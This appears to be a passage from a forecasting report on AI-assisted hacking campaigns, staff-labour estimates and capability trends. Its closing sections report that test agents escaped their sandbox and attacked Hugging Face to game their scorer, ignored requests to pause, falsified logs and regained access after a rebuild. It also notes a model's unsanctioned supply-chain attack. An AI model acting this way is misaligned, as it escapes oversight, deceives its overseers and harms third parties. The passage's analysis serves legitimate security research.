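Checking reduces the gain in output per person most where the AI appeared to save the most labour. At f = 0.9 it removes about 40 percent of the gain, because the extra work falls on the small fraction of staff who remain. The one-fifth allowance for checking is an assumption, and for GTG-1002 it may count some labour twice, because Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent human effort could already include reviewing Claude's results. If it does, the figures without checking are more accurate.

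The formula also leaves out AI's help with other kinds of work, such as sorting stolen data for GTG-1002 and, apparently, writing SilkParasite's malware. It can include them if each kind of work is given its own share of labour and degree of automation. Using the rough staff shares from the four state cases, suppose AI does 85 percent of the tactical work (30 percent of labour), half the tool-building (20 percent) and half the analysis and translation (20 percent). It then does 0.255 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 45.5 percent of all the labour, and the gain is about 1.8 times. In this case, partly automating all three kinds of work saves more labour than fully automating the tactical work alone, which would save 30 percent.

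Building the framework takes additional work. A ten-person unit with f = 0.5 would free 4.25 people, so if two programmers needed three months to build the framework, the unit would recover those six person-months in about six weeks of operations. That is easy to justify for a unit that attacks thirty organisations a month, but a unit that spends a year on one ministry may never reuse the framework, especially if the ministry's systems are unusual.

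If a unit wants to grow its output instead of cutting staff, the people whom AI frees must also be able to do the remaining work, and a hacker can't quickly become a Persian linguist. At i-Soon, reading the stolen files was probably the bottleneck, so doubling the break-ins would have produced more unread files.

Only one outside figure is available to compare with these estimates. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. If staff and effort per attack stayed the same, a doubling would mean that AI did half the labour, which requires f to be about 0.59 when a = 0.85. That value is at the top of the range from the staff counts, but a doubling is still far below a gain of 5 or 10 times.

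The match is only approximate, because a count of attacks leaves out the analysis of whatever the hackers steal. The hackers may also have put less effort into each attack or hired more people. According to Taiwanese researchers cited by Bloomberg, most of these groups used the Chinese model DeepSeek, which was less capable than the leading models but cheaper and less likely to refuse. Better models might have led to a larger increase.

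### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual operators, and that the main difference between criminal and state attackers was now intent, not sophistication. The trade press put the idea more strongly, using "state-level" in the headlines of CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and Riley's (2026) *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. Two of Anthropic's cases, GTG-10007 and GTG-50029, are the best tests of the claim.

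GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. Anthropic describes these two as part of a group of several operators, though CyberScoop's article gives the impression that they ran the operation by themselves. One of the students had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

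The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Lead agents divided reconnaissance and work inside networks among many sub-agents, much as in GTG-1002.

Its most impressive work was what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, an automated search for zero-days. The operators obtained the software that runs network appliances, such as the devices that let employees connect remotely, and loaded it into a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something close to readable code. Claude then traced how the program handled data, guessed where it might be vulnerable and compared the guesses with earlier flaws. It wrote an exploit for each promising guess, tried it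 on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators also found zero-days in a major security product and confirmed them in their laboratory.

i-Soon apparently had nobody who could develop exploits. A group of students and their associates doing this work is therefore the best evidence that AI has narrowed the tooling gap. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many of the appliance findings were real. Applied to 13 possible zero-days, Mythos Preview's rates of one in five on curl and 90.6 percent on a much larger set would give about 3 real ones or about 12. Neither rate comes from this group's system, which tested its exploits automatically and may have discarded many false findings before anyone counted.

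The dozen findings are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the British tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, in which models did much worse at reverse engineering, the analysis of finished software that the foundry relied on. The group may have used a better model or compensated by letting Claude try thousands of times. Many of the findings may also have been worthless.

A successful operation takes more than an exploit that works in a laboratory. Anthropic saw the group try its exploits against appliances belonging to several governments but does not report that any attempt succeeded. It says the group confined its hands-on intrusions to victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the citizens' records from South-East Asia. Anthropic does not explain how the group obtained those records. An automated workflow may have collected them, or the agency may have left them exposed.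 Either way, there is little evidence that the group could take over a defended foreign government network and stay there.

GTG-50029 is a better test of what one person can do. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. The hacker listed 42 targets and got inside at least 14. For a month the whole campaign ran on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use an AI account and bill its owner. The hacker had written a scanner to find these keys in public software packages.

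With Claude's help, the hacktivist also found and exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for running websites. The flaw depended on the timing of a reinstallation and let an outsider create an administrator account without a password. The exploit worked on at least four sites. At one organisation, the hacktivist planted a hidden program for sending commands to the server and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would restore the infection. Agents copied about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

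The hacktivist then built a search engine to identify people affiliated with the targeted political movement. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health numbers, and matched them to individuals. One person did the hacking and also built something comparable to i-Soon's programs for handling stolen data. This supports Anthropic's claim about tools more directly than the number of victims does.

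The hacktivist's success rate of one in three is better than GTG-1002's four in thirty, but the targets were probably easier. Political parties and small media outlets seldom have the security staff of a bank or a large technology company. The hacktivist had also set up a site to leak the stolen files, and so had little need for long-term secrecy. Anthropic doesn't describe the person's earlier experience, so readers can't tell how much of the skill came from Claude.

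Anthropic says the attacks across its cases were familiar ones, using stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. The WordPress flaw was new, but exploiting a weakness in a website is an old method. Ordinary state units mostly work the same way, so the use of familiar methods is not a strong objection to comparing the attackers with them. It does count against comparing the attackers with the best units, and against the word "collapsed".

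The labour formula also suggests that AI narrows the gap between individuals and state units without closing it. If a lone hacker does only tactical work, f is 1 and AI raises output 6.7 times. In a state unit of a hundred people, for whom f is 0.3, AI raises output 1.34 times, so the unit can do the former work of 134 people. The unit's labour therefore falls from a hundred times the individual's to about twenty times (134 ÷ 6.7). The individual gains more because he or she has no managers or translators, but still lacks what those people provide.

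States may also use the savings to improve their best work. Jason Healey, a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued in The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025) that AI makes mid-tier and weaker Chinese teams far more productive and frees elite operators to work on the most hardened targets. He wrote that AI might never break into the best-defended networks alone, but that it would make those missions easier by taking over everything else. On this view, the most capable units are moving further ahead even as individuals catch up with ordinary state operations.

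### Which RAND level the evidence supports

The three AI-assisted operations rank at different levels on RAND's scale depending on whether the measure is labour, skill or stealth. RAND does not use stealth as a separate criterion, so the stealth row is a judgement about how well operators at each level could be expected to avoid detection.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|---|
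| Labour | OC3 | OC3 | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Skill | Between OC2 and OC3 | OC3, perhaps higher | Between OC2 and OC3 |
| Stealth | No evidence above OC2 | No evidence above OC2 | No evidence above OC2 |

GTG-1002 rates highest on labour. Klein and Graham both estimated that the AI did the work of about ten people, the headcount of an OC3 operation. The campaign lasted weeks rather than the months that OC3 allows, but Anthropic cut it short and the framework could presumably have carried on. An OC4 operation takes the labour of a hundred people for a year. If AI multiplied a ten-person unit's output by ten, as the headline figure suggests, the unit would come close to that headcount. With a gain of 1.7, it would do the work of 17 people and stay near OC3. GTG-1002 therefore counts as an OC4 operation only if we assume that a state unit does almost nothing but tactical work.

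GTG-1002's skill rates OC2 because a good professional working alone could use the same open-source tools and ordinary techniques, though few individuals could cover so many stages of an attack equally well. GTG-10007 rates higher because of its exploit research. If most of its appliance flaws are real and work outside the laboratory, that part of the operation would resemble a state unit's. Tests of newer models are consistent with skill around OC3. Carnegie Endowment's *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe’s Governance Gap* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski say a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation. By July 2026 the strongest closed models completed it in six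 or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model released for download, completed it in one out of ten.

Stealth gets the lowest rating because there is no evidence that any of the three operations kept long, undetected access to a watchful victim. Such evidence may exist in victims' logs, and the teams that apparently took over GTG-1002's access may have kept it for months. But they would have had to do so without the accounts that Anthropic banned, and perhaps without AI. SilkParasite is the most convincing example so far of AI in a stealthy operation, but the discipline that kept the group hidden came from its human operators.

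## What the campaigns can and cannot anchor in a forecast

GTG-1002 is most useful to a forecaster as a dated lower bound, meaning a level of ability that AI had reached by a known date and may have reached earlier or exceeded. By September 2025, a version of Claude could do most of the hands-on work of breaking into real organisations if skilled people prepared and supervised it. The extortion case GTG-2002 sets a similar bound for one person working alone.

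Such a bound can show that a forecast was too slow, but not that it was too fast. A forecast that put the first campaign like GTG-1002 in 2027 was more than a year late, and its later milestones probably need to move earlier too. But an earlier campaign could have gone unnoticed, so a forecast of spring 2025 may have been right.

### Why the true limit was probably higher

GTG-1002's operators had to hide their purpose from Claude, and a model may do a task less well without being told what it is for. A group whose model never refused could have given it the whole plan. This is possible with downloadable models, because users can remove their safeguards, but in 2025 those models were weaker than frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts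 the lag at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months by June 2026.

If GTG-1002 used a Claude model from mid-2025, downloadable models would have matched that model sometime between about December 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic interrupted the campaign, and more successful ones may have gone unreported.

Even the same model might have achieved more with more computing. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model could reliably do tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when capped at 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about 4 hours when capped at 50 million. Older models gain less from a higher cap, so the effect was probably smaller in September 2025. But Anthropic hasn't said how much computing the operators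 used, and they may have stopped well short of what the model could do.

### Extrapolating to December 2026

To estimate what a similar group could do by December 2026, 15 months after the campaign, a forecaster might apply a measured growth rate to GTG-1002.

AISI has a suitable measure. It gives each of its hacking tasks a length, the time a human expert would need, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. This length is the model's time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the horizon was doubling: every 8 months, as of November 2025, and every 4.7 months, as of February 2026. Over 15 months:

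- doubling every 8 months gives 2^(15/8), or about 4-fold growth
- doubling every 4.7 months gives 2^(15/4.7), or about 9-fold growth

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The horizon would reach about one hour by December 2026 at the slower of these rates, or nearly two and a half hours at the faster.

Newer results suggest that even the faster rate was too slow. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. By the summer, AISI estimated roughly two hours for the best models with the same cap, close to the higher figure for December. Part of that jump comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models for hacking when it came out.

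AISI lists no newer doubling time among its posts up to late October 2026, but its work on computing budgets suggests a correction. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling every 2.9 months, or about 34-fold growth in 15 months. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different periods. The higher cap also raises the best models' horizon to about 14 hours, while the longest task in AISI's set in May took 12.

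The data behind all these rates are thin. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and for many tasks experts estimated the length without timing anyone. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes the growth over 15 months to between 8-fold and 13-fold. In July 2026 AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill a task was meant to test.

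A more serious weakness is that task length doesn't convert into a share of a campaign. If Claude did 85 percent of the hands-on work in 2025, that share can't grow 9-fold. The human share could shrink, but the human work that Anthropic timed in GTG-1002 was reviews of 2 to 20 minutes, many of which would have fit within Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon. People did them because a mistake could do serious harm or because Claude's reports were unreliable, and a longer horizon isn't evidence that either problem has gone away.

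Task length also doesn't tell us the size of a unit. The estimate that Claude replaced ten people depends on the total work it did, much of it in parallel, whereas a horizon measures the length of a single task. A nine-hour task still needs only one person, and an attacker could run ten times as many copies of a model without lengthening its horizon.

Errors also compound over a campaign. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and the model completes each one 80 percent of the time, the attack succeeds 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). A second, independent try at each step would raise this to 66 percent. In a test, the second try only uses more computing time, but in a real network the first failure may have alerted the defenders.

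### A simulated attack on a company

AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to link many steps together. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The intrusion has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

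GTG-1002 got into real networks seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation. This was possible because people helped Claude in the campaign, and because a real victim may be easier to steal from than the simulation is to complete. A model's failure in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that attackers can't use that model.

Success on a range is also limited evidence. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside. The network contains weaknesses by design and has no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

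*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against active defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks, one business and one military, while another AI agent defended them with standard security software and a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on the business network succeeded, each compromising between 2 and 12 machines, while all ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate.

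It is hard to tell how much the defenders contributed to the military result, because the attackers in the new experiments had only about five and a half hours. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours of cumulative work to take over a military network, compared with 4 hours for a business network. The researchers argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating their scans.

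They also argue that AI has removed the barrier to operating like a state hacking group. Their attacking agents imitated five known groups, and in the successful attacks 55 to 80 percent of the techniques matched the group's published profile. But the agents' instructions included those profiles, and using a group's known techniques doesn't require its patience or resources. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security software.

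### What the operators supplied

In GTG-1002, people provided much that an AI hacking for its own ends would have to provide for itself.

- Goals. An AI would need an aim of its own, would have to work out which break-ins served it, and would have to keep to that aim for as long as the operation lasted.
- Compute and accounts. An AI acting against its developer would have to go on using the developer's machines unnoticed or get a copy of itself running elsewhere. The price of computing may be a small obstacle. AISI put one long attempt at a range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a thousand attempts would cost between $1,190 and $85,000. Getting the money and an account without revealing itself could be harder.
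- Infrastructure. An AI would need its own concealed network and framework, and would have to keep both working.
- Checking. Software can test a password, but an AI would also have to notice when its whole plan rested on a mistake.
- Recovery after discovery. When Anthropic closed the accounts, the operators could have opened new ones or changed to another model. An AI whose developer shuts it down can do nothing more unless another copy is running somewhere else.

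GTG-1002 offers almost no evidence on whether an AI could do these things. An accident at OpenAI ten months later offers some.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no one had directed them to attack it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept most of the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity.

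METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation.

OpenAI dates the main break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Within 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

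The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Many had impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the software that scored their answers. They expected the software to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, and days before the attack the agents had already found a way to produce answers it would have accepted.

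The agents handled some of what GTG-1002's operators had provided. They chose Hugging Face themselves, although the test had given them their original aim. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and used outside services to store files and pass on instructions. They also divided the work, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. But agents sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

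OpenAI supplied the computing, having launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The agents were inconsistent in their checking. They confirmed that stolen credentials worked, but hundreds of them acted on the same false belief about the scoring.

The evidence on recovery is ambiguous. In early July OpenAI rebuilt a system that the agents had compromised, and the rebuild also deleted an earlier message board. Agents had a new one by 8 July. On 19 July agents running a different model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. But the staff who responded in early July had not understood what the message board was for, so they weren't trying to break up a group of cooperating agents. After OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, it blocked the test, and within three days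 it reported that it had shut down the family of models responsible. It found and stopped one remaining version on 29 July.

Secrecy had little to do with how long the agents lasted. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. METR did find that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. However, the falsifications were small, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software.

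METR's three researchers conducted an independent inquiry but spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not set out to verify OpenAI's report. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

### How much of the gap remains

One view is that supervision is now the main difference between current AI systems and an independent attacker, and that this difference is shrinking. Nobody approved the steps of the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the approvals in GTG-1002 may have been optional. OpenAI expects many other models, including downloadable ones, to reach similar ability soon. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

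According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic also found that its own agents had hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure. AISI reported that during one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install.

The opposing view is that strategy, secrecy and endurance against alerted defenders remain untested. The Hugging Face agents planned elaborately for a goal they could have reached without the attack. In what appears to be the AISI case, a student in Texas who thought the agent was a person caught it trying to add malicious code to a public software project. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and was released without catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker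 evidence, because a model can help many attackers without causing one, and successful espionage may stay hidden for months.

The first view is more convincing about getting into networks, and the second about staying in them. A forecaster can date unsupervised intrusion to July 2026 at the latest. By then a developer's unreleased model, with the developer's computing and reduced safeguards, could break into a technology company's live systems without human direction. Drawing a trend line from GTG-1002 to that event would be a mistake, because the models, budgets, safeguards and victims all differed.

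Forecasters have no comparable date for an AI that keeps its access while defenders hunt for it. Hardly anyone has tested current models this way, so the missing date doesn't show that they would fail. AISI plans cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would test more directly whether an AI can stay hidden. But a test lasting hours or days could not show whether an AI can stay in a victim's network for 356 days, as Unit 61398 did on average.
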